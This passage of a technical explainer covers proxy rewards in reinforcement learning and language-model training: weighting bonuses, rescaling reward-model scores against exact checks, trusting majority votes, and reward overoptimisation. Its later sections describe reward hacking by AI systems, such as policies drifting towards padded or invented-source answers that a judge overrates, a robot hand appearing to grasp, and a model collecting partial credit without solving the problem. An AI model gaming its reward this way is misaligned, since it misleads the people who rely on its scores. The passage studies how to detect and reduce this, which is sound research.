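2. Update the policy's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the combined reward.
3. Calculate how a small change in $\phi$ would have changed $\theta'$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ and a sum over the recorded steps $i$, this is approximately

$$\nabla_\phi \theta' \approx \alpha \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, h_{i,t}\,\nabla_\phi z_{i,t}$$

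where $h_{i,t}$ and $z_{i,t}$ are the proxy and its weight $t$ steps after step $i$.

4. Run the new policy and estimate from the true reward alone which of these changes would raise its return, then adjust $\phi$ accordingly.

The method raises the bonus's weight in situations where a larger bonus would have pushed the policy towards better actions. Of the other two methods, one gives the weights to the policy as an input, and the other tracks their influence through all earlier updates.

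Hu and colleagues tested the approach on balancing a pole and on simulated robots. In the pole task, the true reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and the proxy gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the tilt. They also tried harmful proxies. They report that their methods made full use of helpful proxies, ignored unhelpful ones and sometimes made harmful ones helpful. A harmful proxy can become helpful because its weight can be negative, which reverses its sign. But a weight has no effect where the proxy is zero. In the grid, the step back earns no bonus, so no weight can turn it into a penalty.

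The upper level also needs true rewards. If the policy never reaches the goal, its true return is zero whatever the weights, so step 4 gets no useful signal. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) makes the related criticism that the method of Hu and colleagues requires a useful shaping reward to begin with. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the two-level problem is well defined only if the combined reward has a single best policy, or if all its best policies earn the same true return. The grid fails this condition at its critical weight of about 0.021, where going straight to the goal and looping beside it earn the same combined return but true returns of 0.97 and 0.

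Another approach uses the rare true rewards to label other steps. In *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Huang and Sun (2025) train a network to recognise steps that earned a reward. If the network's confidence that a zero-reward step resembles one of them is above a threshold, the step gets the same reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are extremely rare, the best score was nearly twice that of a competing method. Thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 worked best. These results come from three to five runs per setting, and the scores are the best so far, so they don't show any later decline. Confidently mislabelling a step that the agent can repeat would also create a loop like the one in the grid.

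### Requiring a minimum true return

Instead of searching for the right weight, one can set a minimum for the true return and let the algorithm adjust the weight to meet it. Chen and colleagues would ideally require a policy trained with the novelty bonus to earn as much true reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so they train another policy on the true reward alone and use it as the benchmark, $\pi_{\text{bench}}$. The main policy maximises

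$$(1+\alpha)\,J(\pi) + H(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the true return, $H$ is the return from the bonus, and $\alpha$ is an extra weight on the true reward. After a round of training, $\alpha$ changes by

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \beta\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{bench}})]\big)$$

with a step size $\beta$. If the main policy falls behind the benchmark, $\alpha$ rises and the true reward counts for more. In the grid with a bonus of 0.1 per step, going straight to the goal becomes the best behaviour once $\alpha$ exceeds about 3.9.

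On the 61 Atari games, this method beat training on the true reward alone with a probability of 0.65. A constant novelty bonus did so with a probability of 0.49, so it was about as likely to hurt as to help. Chen and colleagues also tuned the constant weight separately for several games. No weight was consistently better, and their method still outperformed the tuned constant weights. In preliminary tests with a different novelty bonus, the gains were less consistent, possibly because the starting value and step size of $\alpha$ suited RND.

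Lee and colleagues argue that a policy trained on the true reward alone is too weak a benchmark for difficult robot tasks, where it often learns very little. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), compares the main policy with a policy $\pi_H$ trained on the heuristic alone:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

Each policy collects half of the data and both learn from all of it, so the total amount of data is the same as in ordinary PPO.

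The main experiments covered 29 simulated tasks, with five runs each. Nine tasks came from a general robotics benchmark and 20 involved a pair of robot hands. The true reward measured progress or whether the robot reached its goal, and the heuristics were the benchmarks' own carefully engineered rewards. HEPO had a 62% probability of beating training on the heuristic alone. None of the other methods improved on the heuristic alone. These included a plain sum with a constant weight, Chen and colleagues' method, and HuRL, a 2021 method that changes the heuristic's weight on a schedule.

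HEPO made a larger difference with poorly designed rewards. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to each write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, then trained policies on all twelve. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the benchmark's own reward. The scores leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Training method | Score | Chance of beating the heuristic alone |
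|---|---|---|
| Heuristic alone | 0.44 | – |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better than the heuristic alone with nine of the twelve rewards. Two students had accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. All twelve rewards were for the same task. Half of the students had used HEPO while refining their rewards, which may have helped HEPO slightly.

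The constraint rules out little when its benchmark policy earns little true reward. In the grid, a policy trained on the heuristic alone learns to loop and earns no true reward, so the main policy can loop without violating HEPO's constraint. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues use would rule out the loop, because a policy trained on the true reward alone would soon find the goal of such a small grid by chance. In a large maze, that policy might never find the goal, and the constraint would rule out nothing because the benchmark's true return would be zero. The results from the students' rewards fit this explanation, since HEPO's score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score from training on the heuristic alone.

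Both methods also need to compare the true returns of two policies throughout training. This is easy in a simulator that reports success after every attempt, but imprecise when people have to judge success. With 20 judged attempts per policy and success rates around 50%, the difference in success rates has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 200 attempts per policy. Lee and colleagues add that training two policies may take too much memory for large language models, and that they have not proved that HEPO converges to the best policy.

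### Recognising a weight that is too high

The combined reward is a poor measure of progress, because it rises both when the agent learns the task and when it learns to exploit the proxy. In the grid with 100-step episodes, an agent that switches from finishing to looping raises its undiscounted combined reward from 1.4 to 5.1 per episode, while its success rate falls from 100% to zero. It is better to plot the true return, the unweighted proxy return and the episode length separately.

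The clearest warning is a true return that falls while the proxy return keeps rising. If episodes also get longer until most reach the time limit, the agent has probably found a loop. A true return that stays near zero is harder to interpret, because the agent may still be progressing toward its first success. In an illustrative navigation task from Chen and colleagues, the true return began to rise only somewhere between 500,000 and a million steps, even though the bonus was helping. With a constraint, an $\alpha$ that keeps rising means the policy is still earning less true reward than the benchmark.

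Recorded attempts can show whether the weight rewards failure. Take a successful attempt with true return $R_s$ and proxy return $H_s$, and a failed one with a lower true return $R_f$ and a higher proxy return $H_f$. The combined reward ranks the success higher only if

$$w < \frac{R_s - R_f}{H_f - H_s}$$

For a direct route and a 100-step loop in the grid, the limit is 0.97/(32.9 − 3.9), or about 0.033. This check can detect the loop only if it is among the recorded attempts. Longer loops would lower the limit.

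A more direct test is to copy the policy partway through training, halve the weight in one copy, and continue training both for the same number of steps. If the copy with the lower weight earns more true reward, the original weight was too high. If its true return drops, the policy probably still needs the bonus. If the two copies behave the same, repeating the test from an earlier checkpoint can help, because a policy that has settled into a loop may take a long time to respond to the new weight.

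## Combining exact checks with cheap scores in language-model training

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the true reward is usually an exact check of its final answer against an answer key. The check takes almost no computing time, but it returns only pass or fail, it can reject correct answers, and somebody has to write the key. A cheap score can add information when all the answers to a question get the same result, or replace the check when there is no key.

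### Why a group that all fails teaches nothing

Much of this training uses GRPO, the group-relative algorithm from the discussion of pass/fail errors. The model writes $G$ answers to each question, often eight, and an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\text{std}(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the question adds nothing to the update.

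If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers in a group pass or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, but 66% at $p = 0.05$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. The model therefore learns least often from the hardest questions. Generating 64 answers instead of eight would reduce the chance at $p = 0.05$ to about 4%, but would take eight times as much computation. Alternatively, a graded proxy can give different rewards to answers that all fail.

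### What the checkers miss

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared several checkers on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems, many of which have answers in awkward formats. They also turned a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, into a checker by accepting every answer that scored above a threshold.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) |
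|---|---|---|
| Strict rule checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, original library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| math_verify, version in the verl training software | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

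The reward model is a poor replacement for the best rule checker. At threshold 5, it accepts slightly more of the correct answers than the checker does, but also nearly a quarter of the wrong ones. Recall minus the false-positive rate, $J$, governs learning from a noisy pass/fail reward. It is 0.68 for the best rule checker and at most 0.51 for the reward model.

The reward model is better at ranking answers to the same question. Tao and colleagues took groups of answers from one training step that included both passes and failures, and measured how often a passing answer outscored a failing one. The median across groups was 92% and the mean 79%. In about one group in seven, the ranking was little better than chance.

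### Rescaling the scores so that they cannot overrule the check

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to add them, with a pass worth 1. A failing answer with a score of 4 then ties with a passing answer with a score of 3. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method of Tao and colleagues, prevents this by rescaling the scores separately among the passing and the failing answers to each question. If $u$ is an answer's position between the lowest score (0) and the highest score (1) among answers with the same check result, its reward is

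$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

The best failing answer gets $\alpha$ and the worst passing answer gets $1-\beta$, so a tie is impossible as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 otherwise. Here are four invented answers with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$:

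| Check | Reward-model score | Plain sum | GRPO weight, plain sum | HERO reward | GRPO weight, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | 6 | +1.26 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| Pass | 3 | 4 | +0.14 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| Fail | 4 | 4 | +0.14 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| Fail | 1 | 1 | −1.54 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

Training with the plain sum makes the better-scoring failure more likely, while training with HERO makes both failures less likely. If a failure was really a correct answer in an unexpected format, HERO wrongly makes it less likely, and the reward model's high score only reduces the penalty from −1.18 to −0.78.

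HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for one question and $\bar\sigma$ its running average over questions, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

With the appendix's settings ($w_{\min} = 0.4$, $w_{\max} = 3$, $k = 6$), a spread 0.5 above average gives a weight of 2.9, and a spread 0.5 below average gives a weight of 0.5. This weighting partly offsets the rescaling, which stretches even trivial score differences to the full range. The paper's formula multiplies the rewards by $w$, but ordinary GRPO cancels any factor shared by the whole group, as it did with the backward correction. $w$ has to multiply the normalised weights $A_i$ instead to have any effect.

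### Results for HERO

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 problems at a time. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of hard-to-check problems, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
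| Half of each | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The best result, 66.3, came from training on problems that the rule checker handles well. HERO's advantage was much smaller when it trained on hard-to-check problems. Tao and colleagues had selected those problems because the model's answers failed the check, so in many groups every answer probably failed, which left HERO with little besides the reward model. On OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, training on easy-to-check problems gave 32.6 with HERO, 30.3 with the rule checker and 28.7 with the reward model.

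A plain weighted sum did not clearly improve on the rule checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check test sets, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4 depending on the weight, while the rule checker alone scored 61.0 and HERO scored 73.2. HERO still reached 69.4 without the weighting by score spread, so most of the improvement came from the rescaling. The test has only 250 problems, so each score has a standard error of about three points. The paper is inconsistent about which version of math_verify was used in training. If it was the original library, which has a recall of 38.6%, the rule-only baseline was weaker than it could have been.

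### Groups that fail entirely

When every answer fails, the reward model alone determines which answers become more likely. Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels $\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ doesn't limit the reward model's influence. Suppose four failing answers score 4, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07 whether $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 0.5. A single correct answer in a group of four would get +1.73, only slightly more than the best-scoring failure here.

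Using a reward model to grade answers that fail the rule checker can help if the model gives higher scores to nearly complete solutions, or to correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected. Grading the failing answers this way, while giving all passing answers the same reward, raised the score on hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4.

But it also exposes training to the reward model's errors. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, its average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there. In HERO, passes on other questions can counteract this drift if there are enough of them. Tracking the share of groups that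 fail entirely is therefore useful, and giving those groups less weight after normalisation may help.

### When a graded reward helps with a nearly unsolvable question

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) compared sparse and dense rewards on a single problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The task was to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on a sparse pass-or-fail reward, and 92.2% after training on a dense reward.

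For the dense reward, an AI judge checked for five solution steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later steps earned more to discourage the model from stopping at the early ones. An answer of 117 earned the full reward of 1, while 118, which results from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. Answers lost reward for repeating steps or omitting the required answer format.

Clay and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, and its success rate stayed at 0% with either reward. But with the dense reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most an answer could earn without being correct. They see this as partial relearning, but it also means the copy collected nearly all the partial credit without ever solving the problem.

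A simpler task, reproducing a film quotation exactly, gave similar results. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation 0.5% of the time before training, 10.0% after training with a pass-or-fail reward, and 48.8% after training with a dense reward for similar spelling. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 attempts and learned nothing from either reward. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with the pass-or-fail reward alone, so a low starting rate doesn't always require a dense reward.

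The AIME reward was unusually accurate because Clay and colleagues designed it for one problem with a known answer and tested the model on that same problem. A general reward model has to grade thousands of problems without a list of steps for each one.

### Using votes where there is no answer key

In specialised fields such as medicine and finance, experts may be able to write answer keys for only some of the questions. For the others, the model's most common answer can serve as the key. If five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, each of the five gets a GRPO weight of +0.77, and each of the other three gets −1.29, even if one of them is correct. The wrong result is then likely to win the next vote by a larger margin. Once all eight answers agree, the weights are zero, so training on the vote can no longer correct the mistake.

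Simply mixing known answers with votes brings little benefit. In *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 1,000 questions with known answers. When 3,000 questions with votes in place of known answers were added, the average was 39.2%.

Their own method, TraPO (Trajectory-based Policy Optimization), uses the questions with keys to decide which votes to trust:

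1. Train on the questions with keys only. Meanwhile, have the model answer the other questions too, and record the votes.
2. After each pass through the data, record a pass rate for every question. This is the share of answers that match the key or, without a key, the majority answer.
3. Average the pass-rate histories of the questions with keys.
4. Compare each other question's history with this average, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two histories have the same shape.
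5. Accept the votes on the most similar questions, along with any above a fixed threshold. Train on them and add their histories to the average.

Suppose the average history of the questions with answer keys is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8. A question with the history 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 has a similarity of 0.99 to that average, and one with 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 has a similarity of 0.80. However, a wrong answer that gains votes steadily, with the history 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, also scores above 0.99. The first step offers some protection because training does not reward a vote until the algorithm accepts it, so growing agreement before then has to carry over from questions with real keys. That protection ends once the algorithm accepts the vote. In tests by Yang and colleagues, accuracy was over 40 percentage points higher on the most similar tenth of questions than on the least similar tenth.

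| Questions with keys | Questions without keys | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000, all votes accepted | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | – | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | – | 45.5% |

TraPO with 4,000 keys scores lower than full supervision on AIME 2024 (24.3 against 25.1) and AMC (60.0 against 62.0), contrary to the abstract's claim that it wins on all benchmarks. Matching full supervision with so few keys is also less impressive than it sounds, because going from 4,000 keys to 45,000 adds only 2.4 points in ordinary training.

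### Looking inside the model

Pass-rate histories fluctuate even when the vote is right, so TraPO rejects many correct votes. In *GeoMin*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that TraPO accepted only 12.3% of correct votes. Their method, also called GeoMin, instead examines the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each answer and keeps only its direction.

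In the first stage, GeoMin trains only on questions with answer keys and learns how the directions of correct and incorrect answers are distributed. It models each set of directions with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. It gives three times the usual weight to questions whose correct and incorrect answers are hard to separate.

The second stage adds questions without keys. Let $d_k$ measure how much closer answer $k$ is to the distribution of correct answers than to that of incorrect ones, summed over the layers that separate the two best. The confidence in a vote is

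$$s = \frac{1}{G}\left(\sum_{\text{majority}} d_k - \sum_{\text{others}} d_k\right)$$

If five majority answers have $d = 2$ and the other three have $d = -1$, then $s = (10 + 3)/8 \approx 1.6$. If the signs are reversed, so that the majority looks wrong and the others look right, $s$ is about −1.6. GeoMin fits two bell curves to the confidence values and accepts votes that more likely belong to the higher curve. Because the hidden states change as the model learns, GeoMin updates the distributions at every step, using fresh answers to questions that have answer keys.

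Zhu and colleagues report that 89.5% of the votes GeoMin accepted were correct and that it accepted 88.5% of all correct votes. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with answer keys for 10% of the questions. With GeoMin, the model averaged 47.9% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for TraPO and 46.7% for full supervision, which used every key. On three general benchmarks, GeoMin scored 69.5% and full supervision 70.0%, so the claim that GeoMin surpasses full supervision holds only for mathematics.

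The votes explain only part of this result. Without the second stage, and so without any votes, GeoMin still scored about 46.2% on mathematics using a tenth of the keys. The votes added only 1.7 points. The fully supervised run seems to have used ordinary GRPO, so some of GeoMin's lead over it may also come from the extra weight GeoMin puts on ambiguous questions. TraPO beat accepting every vote by only 0.6 points here, much less than in its original tests.

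*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later put both methods into one software framework, with tools for choosing which questions to label. Its revised version of TraPO accepts a vote only when the majority is large, has grown during training and has consistently favoured the same answer.

### One proof attempt per question

JURY-RL, which combines voting with Lean proofs, needs no answer keys. It checks only the most common answer to each question, whereas checking every different answer could take eight proof attempts. If Lean confirms the answer, every response that reached it earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

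A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the system confirmed 88.0% of correct answers, and it missed the rest because it could not translate the problem properly or find a proof. Giving every answer zero would teach nothing, so after a failed proof JURY-RL turns to a fallback called ResZero, which holds a second vote among the remaining answers. Let $m$ be the majority's share of all answers. For a remaining answer $i$, let $z_i$ be the share of the other remaining answers that agree with it, and $\bar z$ the average of these shares. The rewards are

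$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,m + c\,m^2 & \text{for majority answers} \\ m\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\,m^2 & \text{for the rest} \end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$. Suppose eight attempts give the answers below and the proof of 12 fails.

| Answer | Votes | Reward for each attempt | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.003 | −0.04 |
| 15 | 2 | +0.086 | +1.46 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.081 | −1.37 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.081 | −1.37 |

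In this example, ResZero has almost no effect on the majority answer, although Chen and colleagues describe it as penalising the unproven majority. It strongly favours 15, which Lean never checked. If the four remaining answers were all different, each would get +1 and each majority answer −1. Training would then strongly discourage the majority answer, even if it was correct and only the proof attempt had failed. Chen and colleagues include the factor $m$ to strengthen the signal when the majority is large, but GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

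They compared ResZero with three other fallbacks. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general skills.

| Reward after a failed proof | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the majority anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| No reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
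| (Training on known answers) | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Under the paper's formula, rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof is the same as plain voting, because the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet plain voting scored 32.6 on the smallest model and 41.4 on the largest, 4.4 and 7.3 points more than the other method. Either the two setups differed in a way the formula leaves out, or repeated runs of the same method can end several points apart. ResZero did better than no reward on all three models, but only by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

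## How the policy moves to outputs that no true label covers

A true label corrects the proxy only for outputs that resemble the labelled one. Training then makes every high-scoring output more common, even if its score is too high. If the correction fits its labels well, any output that still scores too high is unlike the labelled ones, because a label would have lowered its score. The policy therefore drifts towards errors that the labels don't cover. Outputs that score too low become rarer, so the policy loses good behaviour, but these errors don't spread.

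The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and adds that the scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

### The rise and fall in the running example

The three kinds of answer from the running example are enough to calculate the whole course of this drift. Suppose training maximises the average judge score minus a KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

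$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. Padded answers score 0.3 more than concise ones, so their odds relative to concise answers grow by a factor of $e^{0.3/\beta}$. That is 4.5 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 400 at $\beta = 0.05$.

| $\beta$ | Concise | Detailed | Padded | Mean judge score | Mean true reward |
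|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| 0.2 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 5.2% | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 0.1 | 15.8% | 73.7% | 10.5% | 0.779 | 0.721 |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 70.5% | 27.4% | 0.823 | 0.633 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 0.889 | 0.27 |

The judge score rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks early and then collapses. Differentiating the formula shows why:

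$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{proxy}}]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Var}(r_{\text{proxy}}), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(r_{\text{true}}, r_{\text{proxy}})$$

Both right-hand sides are computed over the current policy's answers. A variance can't be negative, so the judge score can't fall. The true reward rises only while the two rewards are positively correlated on those answers. Here the correlation reaches zero at $\beta \approx 0.22$, when padded answers make up about 5% of the output.

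The shift requires no intent from the policy, and no knowledge of the judge or of what the expert wants, because the formula multiplies each answer's probability by a number that depends only on its score. Picking the highest-scoring of 50 answers from the starting policy favours padded ones in the same way, without any training.

Labels from the starting policy can slow the fall in true reward without preventing it. The straight-line correction fitted to labels that include no padded answer halves every gap between judge scores, so training on it with penalty $\beta$ gives exactly the policy that the raw judge gives with $2\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the correction therefore raises the true reward from 0.633 to 0.721, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the true reward still falls to 0.27.

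Suppose an expert finds a padded answer, and the correction lowers the score of all padded answers to 0.2. A rarer error can then dominate the output. If one in 100,000 answers from the starting policy cites invented sources, and the judge scores such answers at 0.95, they make up about 4.5% of the output at $\beta = 0.02$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.01$. An expert would have to grade about 300,000 random answers from the starting policy to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

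### Measuring the fall with an artificial expert

Tracing this curve for a real model requires a great many human grades. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided them by replacing the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the resulting labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, either with PPO or by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$).

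With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The change in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

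Random errors in the proxy would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with mean zero, and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with proxy score $\hat x$, the expected true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. More noise shrinks that share, but the true reward never goes down as the proxy score goes up. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, although noise with a different distribution could also contribute. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen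 optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but going over the same labels four times didn't. A few hundred expert labels are therefore probably too few to learn a whole reward. This finding is less relevant to correcting an existing proxy, which can take fewer labels.

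The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues considered these models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the true reward rose and fell without deliberate manipulation. They warn that the formulas may not hold for systems capable of it.

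### Missing labels and mistaken labels

In those experiments, the large reward model's labels were correct by definition. Human labels can be missing, but they can also be wrong.

In the running example, an expert who reads a padded answer sees the errors. Experts could have graded these answers but hadn't, so the remedy is either to keep the policy near answers they have already graded or to have them grade its current ones.

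These remedies fail when experts cannot judge the output. Suppose padded answers contain errors in a field the expert doesn't know, and the expert gives those answers 0.85. The measured correction is then −0.05 instead of −0.7. Every audit seems to confirm the judge's scores, and further labels only make the mistake look better supported. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this second source of error, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

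Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers with a shared rubric. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews indicated that they disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging more ratings would not settle which answer is right.

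### Rubric-graded training

Some developers now replace the learned reward model with an AI judge that grades each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had the model answer 1,000 other questions from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those answers. The stronger judge's scores stand in for the true reward here, but they are not expert grades.

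Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A constant difference in leniency between the judges could explain the size of the gap, but not why one curve falls while the other rises. Ordinary overfitting to the training questions isn't a sufficient explanation either, since both judges graded the same new answers against the same rubrics. The stronger judge's errors might have changed along with the answers, but some signs of decline don't depend on either judge. Late in training, every science answer ran to the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

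Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. At every step, it drops a random share of each rubric's criteria and grades all answers to a question on the criteria that remain. A template that makes answers "well organised" gets no reward for doing so on steps that omit that criterion.

On average, dropout does not change which answers the reward favours. Let $u$ be an answer's lead over its group in weighted points, made up of leads $u_k$ on the individual criteria. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being left out, the lead has

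$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k u_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of four. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The extra noise may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against a trick that wrongly raises the judge's scores on most criteria at once.

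The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Peak scores with and without dropout are much closer than scores late in training, so the method mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none.

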